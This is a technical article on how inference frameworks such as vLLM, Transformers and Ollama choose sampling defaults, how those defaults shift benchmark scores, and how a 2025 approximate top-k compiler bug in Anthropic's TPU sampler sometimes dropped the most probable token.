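vLLM's server code settles each field separately. For temperature, top-p, top-k, min-p and the repetition penalty, it uses the first value it finds in this order:

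1. the value in the request;
2. the value in the generation configuration the server has loaded;
3. vLLM's neutral default, which is 1 for temperature, top-p and the repetition penalty, and 0 (off) for top-k and min-p.

The server's operator can change the second level. The vLLM option `--override-generation-config` accepts values such as a temperature of 0.5 and merges them with those in the model's file, or uses them alone if `--generation-config vllm` has turned the file off. The operator can also have vLLM load the file from a different folder.

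vLLM chooses the value for each setting separately, so a request that sets only the temperature still uses the developer's top-p and top-k. This can produce a combination that the evaluator didn't choose and the developer never recommended.

Some settings don't follow this order. Presence and frequency penalties are zero unless the request sets them, whatever the file contains. If the file contains a value for max_new_tokens, vLLM applies it as a limit on every request to the server, so longer answers are truncated even when an evaluator's request allows them.

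The batch chat endpoint, which takes several conversations in one request, has its own defaults. If the request leaves out the temperature, the endpoint fills in 0.7 as though the user had chosen it, which overrides the stored temperature. It also fills in neutral values for top-p, min-p and the repetition penalty, overriding the stored ones. It has no default for top-k, so the stored top-k still applies. Qwen2.5-VL would therefore run on this endpoint at T = 0.7 with no top-p filter, but its stored top-k would still leave only one candidate token.

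An evaluator who can't restart the server can still get neutral settings by sending every value explicitly. vLLM accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, but that API has no top-k setting. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, someone using OpenAI's Python client therefore has to put top-k in a separate field for extra parameters. A script written for OpenAI's own models will normally lack that field.

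Other frameworks have similar rules. Modular documents the same three levels for its own framework, and OpenVINO's *OpenAI API chat/completions endpoint* describes a server where the model's file also overrides the defaults.

### Offline use and the SamplingParams object

In offline use, a Python program loads the model directly and can pass its settings in an object called SamplingParams. If the program passes no object, vLLM 0.8.0 and later build one from the stored values. If it does pass one, that object replaces all the stored values, including those for fields the program didn't set. Wang had at first thought that the new default affected only the server, but another developer corrected this in the same thread and explained the effect of passing an object.

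This is why Wang's offline test behaved normally. The test built an object that set only the temperature, to 10, so top-p and top-k went back to their neutral values. Furiosa's *SamplingParams class*, from the documentation of another framework with a similar interface, describes the same all-or-nothing rule. To change only the temperature and keep the other stored settings, a program has to get the default object from vLLM, edit its temperature and pass it back, as the version 0.6.6 example does.

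The table shows what happens to an evaluation of Qwen2.5-VL that asks for a temperature of 0.7 and sets no filters:

| How the evaluation runs | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, version 0.7.3 | 0.7 | 1 | off |
| Server, version 0.8.0 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Server, version 0.8.0, with `--generation-config vllm` | 0.7 | 1 | off |
| Offline, version 0.8.0, new SamplingParams object | 0.7 | 1 | off |
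| Offline, version 0.8.0, edited default object | 0.7 | 0.001 | 1 |

A report that gave only "vLLM 0.8.0, temperature 0.7" would fit four of these rows, two with ordinary sampling and two with effectively greedy decoding. If A is the right answer in the five-token example, the model writes it 76.1% of the time with ordinary sampling and every time with effectively greedy decoding.

The difference is larger for tests that allow several attempts. Some benchmarks sample ten answers to each question and count the question as solved if any answer is right. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of solving the question within ten. If the sampler can choose from only one candidate token at each step, the ten attempts are identical apart from small arithmetic differences, so the other nine barely raise the chance of success.

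Evaluations at temperature zero are safer, but the repetition penalty still applies, and vLLM takes it from the settings file stored with the model if the request doesn't set it.

### Should a framework use the developer's settings?

The argument for the new default is that the developer knows the model. Wang writes in the documentation that the recommended settings will give the best results in most cases. Neutral settings also don't suit every model. In La Rosa's tests, Llama-3.1-8B did worse at vLLM's neutral temperature of 1.0 than at 0.7. Someone who installs a model to chat with it and has never heard of top-p is probably better off with values the developer has tried.

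Those values suit the task the developer had in mind, which may not be the user's. Qwen2.5-VL's settings make sense for reading the text in a photograph, where only one answer is right, but not for generating ten different captions for that photograph.

The argument against the switch is that stored settings make comparisons between models harder to interpret. Suppose two models have the same logits as the five-token example, and a script tests both at T = 1 without setting top-p. The first model's repository has no generation_config.json, and the second's file sets top-p to 0.8. The first model writes A 63.6% of the time. The second has only A and B left to choose from, so it writes A 73.1% of the time and appears almost ten points better.

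The file can also change while the weights stay the same. In *Update generation_config.json*, chriswritescode proposed editing a published model's file to stop the model from looping under SGLang. That request was closed, but accepting a similar one would change the results of later evaluations, even on the same version of vLLM. Evaluators can guard against this with vLLM's `--revision` option, which loads the model's repository from a particular commit.

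For everyday use, the case for the developer's settings is stronger. For a comparison, an evaluator could reasonably use the same settings for every model or each model's recommended settings, but these measure different things, so the choice should be deliberate. Defaults can measurably change benchmark scores, so readers need to know the settings that took effect as well as those in the script. vLLM can log each request's parameters, but only if the operator turns on `--enable-log-requests`, which is off by default. Its responses do include a fingerprint by default, made up of the vLLM version and a short hash of the server's configuration. An evaluator can use it to detect an upgrade between two runs, but not to find the sampling values.

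### Log-probabilities before and after the sampler

vLLM's switch to log-probabilities computed from the original logits came with the V1 engine, as an early user guide from vLLM warned, so version 0.8.0 brought that change to many users too.

According to vLLM's current guide, this is still the default, and the `--logprobs-mode` option controls it. The default value, `raw_logprobs`, returns log-probabilities from before any processing, while `processed_logprobs` returns them after all processing, including temperature, top-k and top-p. The other two values, `raw_logits` and `processed_logits`, return logits from the same two stages.

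For the five-token example at T = 2 with top-k = 2, the two kinds of log-probability are:

| Token | Raw | Processed |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.45 | −0.47 |
| B | −1.45 | −0.97 |
| C | −2.45 | −∞ |
| D | −3.45 | −∞ |
| E | −4.45 | −∞ |

With Qwen2.5-VL's stored top-k of 1, every token the model writes would have a processed log-probability of zero, which means a probability of 1. The raw log-probabilities would still show how likely each token was before the sampling settings were applied.

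The choice of mode does not affect the log-probabilities of prompt tokens, because these never pass through the sampler. Evaluations that score a fixed answer by placing it in the prompt therefore get the same numbers in either mode.

The processed values matter mainly for reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a model on its own outputs and may need the probability with which the sampler drew each token. The processed modes originally left out some of the final steps. *[Sampler] Support returning final logprobs* (22quinn, 2025), a change that vLLM's developers merged that August, added them, so the same option name returned different numbers in version 0.10.2. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a team training models with the prime-rl library reported worse results after upgrading to that version and suspected the sampler. Exporting the log-probabilities at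 an earlier stage made no difference, and the team eventually traced the problem to how its own software loaded saved models.

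## One set of weights in five inference frameworks

Upgrading vLLM can change the settings that a script doesn't specify, and so can moving a model to a different inference framework. Switching frameworks can also change the exact tokens of the prompt and the arithmetic that produces the logits. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, measured the combined effect of switching frameworks on three small instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

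Three of the five frameworks run the same underlying code. The baseline was a direct call to the Transformers library. The Transformers pipeline is a convenience wrapper around that call, and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications, wraps the pipeline. The other two were vLLM 0.8.5 and Ollama, which runs models with llama.cpp. Ollama needs the weights in a different file format, so only its copies were converted. All five ran at 16-bit precision on one consumer graphics card.

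Four of the six benchmarks test factual knowledge: MMLU, TriviaQA, and TruthfulQA in a multiple-choice and a free-text version. The other two, BBQ and StereoSet, test for social bias. Together they give 14 measures, which Masoudian and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. Each model produced about 7.2 million answers in four generation modes:

- **Greedy:** temperature zero, a limit of 256 new tokens and one answer per question.
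- **Matched sampling:** T = 0.7, top-p = 0.9, top-k = 50, a repetition penalty of 1.1 and 256 tokens in every framework, with five answers per question.
- **Default sampling, fixed length:** each framework's own sampling settings, but still 256 tokens and five answers.
- **All defaults:** each framework's own settings, including its length limit, with five answers.

### The defaults

These are the default settings that Masoudian and colleagues list. The Transformers rows also cover the pipeline and LangChain.

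| Framework | Model | T | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Transformers | Gemma-3-1B | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Transformers | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 1.1 | 20 |
| vLLM | all three | 1.0 | 1.00 | off | 1.0 | 16 |
| Ollama | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | unlimited |
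| Ollama | Gemma-3-1B | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.1 | unlimited |
| Ollama | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | unlimited |

Someone who runs Llama-3.2-1B without choosing a temperature gets 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, depending on the framework. In the five-token example, these temperatures alone would make the model write A 81%, 71% or 64% of the time, respectively.

Transformers takes most of its values from the file stored with the model and uses its own defaults for the rest. Hugging Face's *Generation*, which documents version 4 of the library, lists fallback values of 50 for top-k and 20 tokens for length. The version 5 documentation no longer lists a default length. The vLLM row is neutral because Masoudian and colleagues read it from a fresh SamplingParams object, but a vLLM 0.8.5 server would have used the values stored with the model.

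### Score gaps under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so any gap comes from something else in the framework. The table gives the average absolute gap from the baseline, in points on a 100-point scale. The number in parentheses is how many of the 11 measures that allow a question-by-question test showed a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
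|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 (0) | 4.9 (6) | 0.1 (0) | 5.5 (9) |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 (0) | 0.2 (2) | 0.0 (0) | 1.0 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 (0) | 0.9 (8) | 2.5 (10) | 1.1 (7) |

No framework is consistently far from the baseline. vLLM matches it almost exactly on Llama and Gemma but has the largest gap on Qwen. LangChain runs the same weights through the same code as the baseline, so its 4.9-point gap on Llama can't come from differences in arithmetic. Masoudian and colleagues attribute that gap to the way LangChain handles the prompt. For Ollama, they could not separate the effects of the converted weights, the prompt template and the tokenizer.

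### What the 39% figure measures

To compare the four modes, Masoudian and colleagues calculated the variance of the five scores (one per framework) for each pair of model and benchmark, then averaged the variances over all 18 pairs. If four frameworks gave identical scores and the fifth gave a score 5 percentage points away, the variance would be 0.0004.

| Mode | Variance between frameworks | Increase | Share of the final figure |
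|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.00074 | – | 39% |
| Matched sampling | 0.00112 | 0.00038 | 20% |
| Default sampling, fixed length | 0.00118 | 0.00006 | 3% |
| All defaults | 0.00190 | 0.00072 | 38% |

The 39% is the greedy variance divided by the variance with all defaults. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this share to the framework itself and the remaining 61% to sampling noise and default settings. They caution that the split reflects successive steps and is not an exact causal breakdown. It also depends on the choice of frameworks. The baseline and the pipeline give the same scores under greedy decoding, so replacing one of them with a less similar framework would probably have raised the variance.

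They attribute the second step, an increase of 0.00038 in variance, to sampling noise, which is probably too small to explain it. The smallest benchmark has 817 questions. With five answers to each, random draws can add at most 0.25 / 4,085, or about 0.00006, to the variance of a right-or-wrong score. The larger benchmarks have 5 to 70 times as many questions, so their noise is smaller. Some of the increase may come from frameworks that apply the same settings differently, as llama.cpp does when it filters before applying temperature.

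The last two rows differ only in the length limit. Going from matched sampling to all defaults adds 0.00078 to the variance, but 0.00072 of that appears only when the length limit is also left to the framework, which allows 16 tokens in vLLM, 20 in Transformers and an unlimited number in Ollama. Most of the rise therefore can't be attributed to temperature. A 16-token limit alone can ruin a score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with greedy decoding, changed only the limit, and found that the model scored 1.36% with 16 tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. The short-answer benchmarks in the five-framework study are less vulnerable, but an answer that opens with a sentence of explanation can still exceed the limit.

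The averages hide a difference between models. These are the average gaps from the baseline on the factual benchmarks, in points:

| Model | Greedy | Matched sampling | Default sampling, fixed length | All defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.7 |

The gap between frameworks stays small for Gemma and Qwen until the length limit changes, but for Llama it jumps as soon as the frameworks use their own sampling settings. Masoudian and colleagues suggest that longer answers let the frameworks diverge more, but Llama's gap was only 2.1 points under the same 256-token limit when sampling was matched. The frameworks' default temperatures for Llama range from 0.6 to 1.0, so temperature may well matter for this model.

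The baseline also makes it hard to say how much of Llama's 9.5 points is due to temperature. The direct call and the pipeline have the same listed defaults, and with matched sampling they differed significantly in only 2 of 33 comparisons (three models on 11 measures). With default sampling and a fixed length, they differed significantly in 17, including 10 of the 11 for Llama, so at least one of them probably ran with settings other than those listed.

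The mode made little difference on the bias benchmarks. Llama's gap stayed around 4 points in all four modes, and the other two models' gaps stayed below 1 point.

### Qwen and the repetition penalty

Under greedy decoding, vLLM's outputs matched those of Transformers almost perfectly for the other two models, but not for Qwen. Masoudian and colleagues attribute the gap to vLLM's kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, which can round numbers differently. The repetition penalty may be a simpler explanation. In their table of defaults, Qwen is the only model whose penalty differs between the two frameworks, at 1.1 in Transformers and 1.0 in vLLM. The settings they list for greedy decoding are the temperature, the switch that turns sampling off, the seed and the token limit, but not the repetition penalty. If they left the penalty at its default, Transformers penalized repeated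 tokens in Qwen's answers and vLLM did not.

This is an inference from the published settings, and the paper contains no run that would confirm it. But the effect could be large enough to matter. A repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers a logit of 20 to 18.2, and it also applies to tokens in the prompt, which often include words that belong in the answer.

Several of the paper's results fit this explanation:

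- vLLM used its own kernels for all three models, but only Qwen's scores moved.
- Ollama's default penalty for Qwen is 1.1, as in Transformers. Its gap on Qwen is less than half of vLLM's, despite the converted weights and separate tokenizer.
- When every framework used a penalty of 1.1, in the matched mode, Qwen's factual gap fell from 1.7 points to 0.7, while the gaps for Llama and Gemma grew.
- The changes in Qwen's answers leaned in one direction. Masoudian and colleagues report an effect size that is 0 when gains and losses balance and 1 when every change goes the same way. For vLLM it averaged 0.38 on Qwen, roughly a 69-to-31 split, against 0.11 on Llama and 0.12 on Gemma. Rounding differences would more naturally push answers both ways.

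The mismatch in penalties may explain only part of the gap. With default sampling and a fixed length, the mismatch returned, but Qwen's factual gap stayed at 0.8 points. When the penalties matched, vLLM still differed from the baseline on 8 of 11 measures.

The vLLM forum thread *Transformers `do_sample=False` vs SamplingParms `temperature=0` gives different results* offers a small independent clue. A user asked the same Qwen model "How are you?" in both frameworks at 32-bit precision, where rounding errors are much smaller. The user set the repetition penalty to 1.0 in vLLM and left it unset in Transformers. Both answers began by explaining that an AI language model doesn't have feelings. vLLM's answer continued with a comma and "but I'm", while the Transformers answer continued with "or emotions like humans". The comma had already appeared earlier in the sentence, so a repetition penalty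 would have lowered its logit at this point. An automated reply in the thread attributed the difference to kernels, batching and numerical precision.

Qwen's example for running the related 7B model in vLLM explicitly sets a repetition penalty of 1.05, along with the other recommended settings. An evaluator who copies only the temperature would omit the penalty. To test whether the penalty explains the gap, someone could repeat the greedy runs with it set to 1.0 in every framework. If the gap closed, avoidable differences in settings would account for part of the 39%. The same check would be useful for Llama and Gemma in Ollama, where the default penalty is 1.1, compared with 1.0 in Transformers.

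### Why more answers change than the average suggests

An average score can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions in two frameworks, with these results:

| | Right in framework 2 | Wrong in framework 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in framework 1** | 520 | 80 |
| **Wrong in framework 1** | 90 | 310 |

The model scores 60% in framework 1 and 61% in framework 2, but its answers to 170 questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a disagreement rate of 17%. The disagreement rate can never be smaller than the change in score, because gains and losses offset each other in the score but both count as disagreements. The two are equal only if every change goes the same way.

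For right-or-wrong measures, Masoudian and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose verdicts changed. Its basic statistic is (gains − losses)² / (gains + losses), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. In the example, the statistic is 100 / 170, or 0.59, so the score did not change significantly even though 17% of the verdicts changed. On a very large benchmark, a tiny change in the score can be significant. BBQ has 58,492 questions, so 600 gains and 500 losses would change the score by less than 0.2 points but give a statistic of 9.1. The counts of significant differences are therefore a poor guide to their size.

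Masoudian and colleagues called a case severe if more than 5% of a benchmark's verdicts changed. Each model had 16 cases per benchmark, one for each combination of framework and mode. Llama had 14 severe cases on each of MMLU, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and BBQ, and its disagreement reached 48% on StereoSet. Gemma had at most 4 severe cases on any benchmark, and its disagreement never exceeded 13%. Qwen had between 0 severe cases, on StereoSet, and 15, on TriviaQA. These counts overstate the effect of the framework because 12 of the 16 combinations involve sampling, which can change verdicts even within one framework. If a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right, two independent runs in the same framework will disagree on it 42% of the time.

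Greedy decoding removes that complication, but even within one framework, changing a setting can affect the text, verdicts and score to different degrees. Verma ran Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K in vLLM with prefix caching on and off. Prefix caching saves time by reusing the computation for a beginning that several prompts share, but it can slightly alter the arithmetic. The text differed on 43.3% of questions. On 2.0% a right answer became wrong, and on 2.9% a wrong one became right, so accuracy rose by only 0.9 points.

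### Larger models and longer answers

Masoudian and colleagues tested models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly on short answers. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on longer work: GSM8K, GPQA, short factual questions from SimpleQA and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama and LMDeploy (another serving framework) against Transformers as the reference.

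Their controls were tighter. They formatted every prompt outside the framework, sent one request at a time, and used greedy decoding and 16-bit weights on a single data-center GPU. The output limit was 2,048 tokens for standard models and 32,768 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They ran each configuration with twelve seeds. These are the GSM8K scores for three of the models, in percent:

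| Framework | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 84.23 | 78.47 | 90.83 |
| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 78.24 | 90.45 |
| SGLang | 84.23 | 78.24 | 90.45 |
| vLLM | 83.85 | 78.32 | 90.47 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 73.54 | 90.45 |
| Ollama | 74.30 | 61.87 | 90.75 |

The DeepSeek reasoning model has the largest spread in the study, 16.60 points. Ollama and llama.cpp differ by more than 16 points on this model. Since Ollama builds on llama.cpp, the arithmetic they share is unlikely to be the cause.

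Pape and colleagues found two defaults behind most of Ollama's shortfall. Ollama added a start-of-text token to prompts that they had already formatted, and it applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 even under greedy decoding. They corrected one at a time:

| Change in Ollama | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.30 | 61.87 |
| Without the extra start token | 82.64 | 69.22 |
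| With the repetition penalty at 1.0 | 75.97 | 73.54 |

For Llama, the two gains total 10.0 points, about the same as Ollama's 9.9-point gap from Transformers. For the DeepSeek model, they total 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so the two effects must overlap if correcting both would only bring Ollama level with Transformers. LMDeploy also added a start token for the DeepSeek model, and removing it raised the score from 73.54% to 78.24%. With that correction, every framework except Ollama scores between 78.24% and 78.47%.

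The best available evidence that the penalty explains Qwen's gap in the smaller study is the DeepSeek model's gain of 11.67 points when its penalty was turned off. That gain shows that a penalty of 1.1 can greatly change a score at temperature zero, but the effect varies a lot between models, so it may not have done so for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Turning off the penalty left Qwen3 4B's overall score unchanged, though some individual answers changed.

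Other differences remained after these corrections. Pape and colleagues switched off or patched several speed optimizations one by one, and each changed GPQA accuracy by 0 to 3.54 points, in no consistent direction. GPQA has 198 questions, so the largest change is a net seven answers. The differences between frameworks persisted when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of decoding greedily, and the largest spread was 17.2 points on a different GPU.

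Pape and colleagues also found that final answers changed more often than the difference in scores suggests. The DeepSeek model gave a different final answer in Ollama than in Transformers on 27.37% of GSM8K questions, more than 360 of 1,319, while its score fell by 16.60 points. Their measure is broader than that of Masoudian and colleagues because it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. On GPQA, the same model's answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in Transformers.

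The two studies agree that the framework can change scores at temperature zero, that its effect depends heavily on the model, and that prompt handling is one of the causes. In both, a Llama model scored very differently in Ollama than in Transformers, while vLLM stayed close to the reference. They differ on how much of the effect they attribute to arithmetic. Pape and colleagues tested causes separately and traced the largest gaps to defaults that a user can correct. Masoudian and colleagues did not test them separately, so their explanation for Qwen has less support.

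Neither study suggests that changing the framework would usually change how models rank. Pape and colleagues found the same order as in Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of framework and benchmark. The exception was GPQA in LMDeploy, where the DeepSeek model moved ahead of Qwen3 4B by one correct answer, 71 (35.86%) to 70 (35.35%). The order is more likely to change when each model runs in a different framework. On GSM8K, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than the DeepSeek model when both run in Ollama or both run in Transformers, but lower when Llama runs in Ollama and the DeepSeek model runs in Transformers.

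Readers often can't check for this. Pape and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 35,000 papers from five major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found 9,018 that used open models to generate text. Of the 2,257 that released no code, only 36% named the framework. Among the papers with a GitHub repository, about 63% listed the software it depended on, though such lists don't always include version numbers.

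## The 2025 fault in Claude's token selection

The company that runs a hosted model also controls its sampler, and the user normally sees only the text. In August and September 2025, a fault in the sampler for Anthropic's Claude models sometimes discarded the most probable token, even when the user's settings were correct. The main account is Anthropic's engineering report *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on September 17, 2025.

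Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The sampler fault arose on TPUs. It affected Anthropic's own service but not the versions of Claude sold through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI.

### Three errors in the same weeks

The report describes three separate errors that overlapped in time:

| Error | What happened | Models and dates |
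|---|---|---|
| Routing | Short requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens | Sonnet 4, from August 5; Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 |
| Output corruption | A wrong configuration on TPU servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25 to 28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
| Approximate top-k | A compiler bug sometimes gave the sampler the wrong candidate tokens | Haiku 3.5 (confirmed), Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 (suspected), from August 25 or 26 |

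The report gives the share of requests or users affected only for the routing error. That error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Without such a figure for the top-k fault, nobody outside Anthropic knows how many answers it changed.

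The output corruption is easier to confuse with the top-k fault because it also began on TPUs in late August and led to wrong tokens. It put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors into code. But it had a different cause, and Anthropic fixed it separately, on September 2.

Sonnet 4 was exposed to both of these errors and possibly to the top-k fault, so a strange Sonnet 4 answer from the end of August could have any of several causes. Haiku 3.5 is the clearest case because the report links it only to the top-k fault.

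### How a difference in precision can remove the top token

The fault's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU sampler occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to steps in the sampler that ran at different numerical precisions.

Claude's next-token probabilities were in bf16, a 16-bit number format. It has 8 bits for the exponent, which sets a number's scale, and 8 for the significand, which holds its digits (Higham, 2020, *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic*). One significand bit is implied rather than stored, which leaves room for the sign. The 32-bit format fp32 covers the same range with a 24-bit significand. Between 0.5 and 1, neighboring numbers are about 0.004 apart in bf16 and about 0.00000006 apart in fp32. bf16 uses less memory than fp32, and according to Google Cloud, a bf16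 multiplier takes up an eighth of the chip area of an fp32 one.

The part of a TPU that handles operations such as comparisons works natively in fp32. XLA, the compiler that turns a program into TPU instructions, can therefore save time by running some bf16 operations in fp32. The `xla_allow_excess_precision` option, which is on by default, permits this. As a result, two steps that should use the same probability can use slightly different values for it.

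The top token can disappear when one step compares probabilities in bf16 and a later step uses fp32. Suppose the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. In fp32 the first is ahead, but in bf16 both round to 0.4004. If the first step keeps a single candidate using the bf16 values, it may keep the wrong one. The later fp32 step can't correct the mistake, because the leading token has already been dropped.

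The sampler can also discard the top token without a near-tie. Suppose that, at temperature zero, it finds the highest probability and discards every token below it. In the five-token example, A's probability is 0.6364 in fp32 and 0.6367 in bf16. If the sampler stores the maximum in bf16 but compares it with the fp32 values, A's fp32 probability is below the stored maximum, so the sampler discards A.

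In both examples, the model computes the logits correctly and the sampler introduces the error. Rounding in the model's own computation is a separate problem that can change the logits.

### Why the sampler used an approximate top-k

Claude's sampler normally applied a top-p filter at 0.99 or 0.999, which requires finding the most probable tokens. Anthropic's models are so large that each is split across dozens of chips or more, so sorting the probabilities means coordinating data between chips, which is slow on TPUs. To save time, the sampler used an operation called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens. This internal step was separate from any top-k value a user might set.

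Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022), in *TPU-KNN*, designed the operation at Google for searching large databases. A TPU is extremely fast at multiplying matrices and much slower at almost everything else. By their figures, the TPU V4 can perform 274 trillion matrix operations a second but only 4.3 trillion operations of other kinds, including the comparisons that sorting requires. Their method cuts down the sorting:

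1. Divide the full list into L bins.
2. Keep only the largest value in each bin.
3. Sort those L values and return the top K.

The method makes a mistake when two of the true top K values fall into the same bin, because it keeps only the larger one. If the values are spread over the bins at random, the expected recall, meaning the share of the true top K that the method returns, is at least

((L − 1) / L)^(K − 1)

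The user chooses a target for recall, and the software calculates how many bins it needs. JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing, sets the default target at 0.95. For the top 40 tokens at that target, the formula gives a minimum of 761 bins. The final sort then covers roughly 761 values instead of a full vocabulary of, for example, 150,000 tokens.

*Faster Approx. Top-K* (Samaga, Yerram and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for both versions on a related task, selecting the largest 2% of the values in one of a model's internal layers. On a TPUv5e chip, the exact version took 27 times as long as the matrix multiplication that produced the values, and the approximate version took 9 times as long.

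The approximation mostly drops less probable tokens, which matter little. With 761 bins, the second most probable token has only a 0.13% chance of being lost because it shares a bin with the top one. The 40th has about a 5% chance of sharing a bin with any higher-ranked token. The most probable token is always the largest value in its bin, so the method can't lose it when it works as designed. Claude's sampler therefore lost that token because of a bug, not because of the approximation.

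### What the August rewrite exposed

On August 11, 2025, Anthropic's engineers merged a change that included a minimal program reproducing the problem from December. The program showed that the compiler had been doing what `xla_allow_excess_precision` allows. The engineers then rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision mismatch and better handle tokens near the top-p cutoff. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. The report gives the deployment date as August 25 in one place and August 26 in another.

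The workaround had also been hiding a bug in the way the compiler translated approximate top-k. With the workaround gone, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. (A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together.)

If the top token disappears from the five-token example at T = 1, the sampler shares out its probability among the others:

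| Token | Intended | With A missing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.636 | 0 |
| B | 0.234 | 0.644 |
| C | 0.086 | 0.237 |
| D | 0.032 | 0.087 |
| E | 0.012 | 0.032 |

The damage can be worse where the model is nearly certain. In the rainbow example, if "light" (98.3%) were dropped and no other filter applied, the sampler would choose "sunlight" (1.3%) about three times in four, and otherwise one of the words that had shared the remaining 0.4%. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the most likely token is no longer among the candidates. Even greedy decoding would pick "sunlight" whenever the fault occurred.

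Engineers found the bug hard to isolate. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Batch size may explain some of this variation, since it can depend on how many other people are using the service.

Anthropic also found that its small test program for the top-k bug gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs). This is probably because, according to the JAX source code, the approximate method runs only on TPUs, and JAX uses a normal sort on other devices. A test on an engineer's own computer would therefore have skipped the faulty operation.

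### The rollbacks and the move to exact top-k

Anthropic first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on September 4. User reports about Opus 3 then turned out to match the fault, and Anthropic rolled back the code for that model on September 12. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too as a precaution.

Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), gives slightly different dates, listing Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected from August 26 to September 5. An evaluator checking old results should allow a day on either side.

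For a lasting fix, Anthropic switched to exact top-k and moved some more operations to fp32. Its engineers had found that exact top-k no longer had the large speed penalty it once did, and they accepted a small loss of efficiency. They also worked with Google's XLA team on the compiler bug.

The fix could also change outputs slightly. According to the report, exact top-k may include or exclude different tokens near the top-p cutoff, and a few users might benefit from adjusting their top-p. Two runs with identical settings, one before the rewrite and one after the fix, could therefore draw from slightly different sets of tokens, even though the sampler had no known fault at either time.

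### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed it

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and tried each change on a small group of servers. None of this caught the problem. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so an answer with one wrong token can still reach the right result.

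Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, and a fault ruins 1% of its answers. The expected score falls to 79.2%, but chance typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points. A benchmark of that size would probably not reveal the fault even if it ran on the affected servers.

The three errors produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the faulty answers. Anthropic had no clear way to connect a rise in complaints with a particular change to its systems.

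In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, and build better tools for investigating complaints. Testing on live systems is especially useful for a fault that depends on batch size, because a separate test setup may never produce the batches that trigger it.

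InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and objected that Anthropic's planned changes relied on still more evaluations. The criticism has some merit, since an engineer can check that the most probable token is among the candidates, or compare repeated draws with the expected probabilities, without running a benchmark. But a test of the sampler alone might well have passed, because the bug depended on the surrounding operations. The test would have had to run inside the full program, on TPUs and at many batch sizes.

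### What outsiders could have detected

Users noticed that something was wrong. On its incident page, Anthropic credits detailed reports from the community with helping to isolate the bugs, and the Opus 3 rollback followed such reports.

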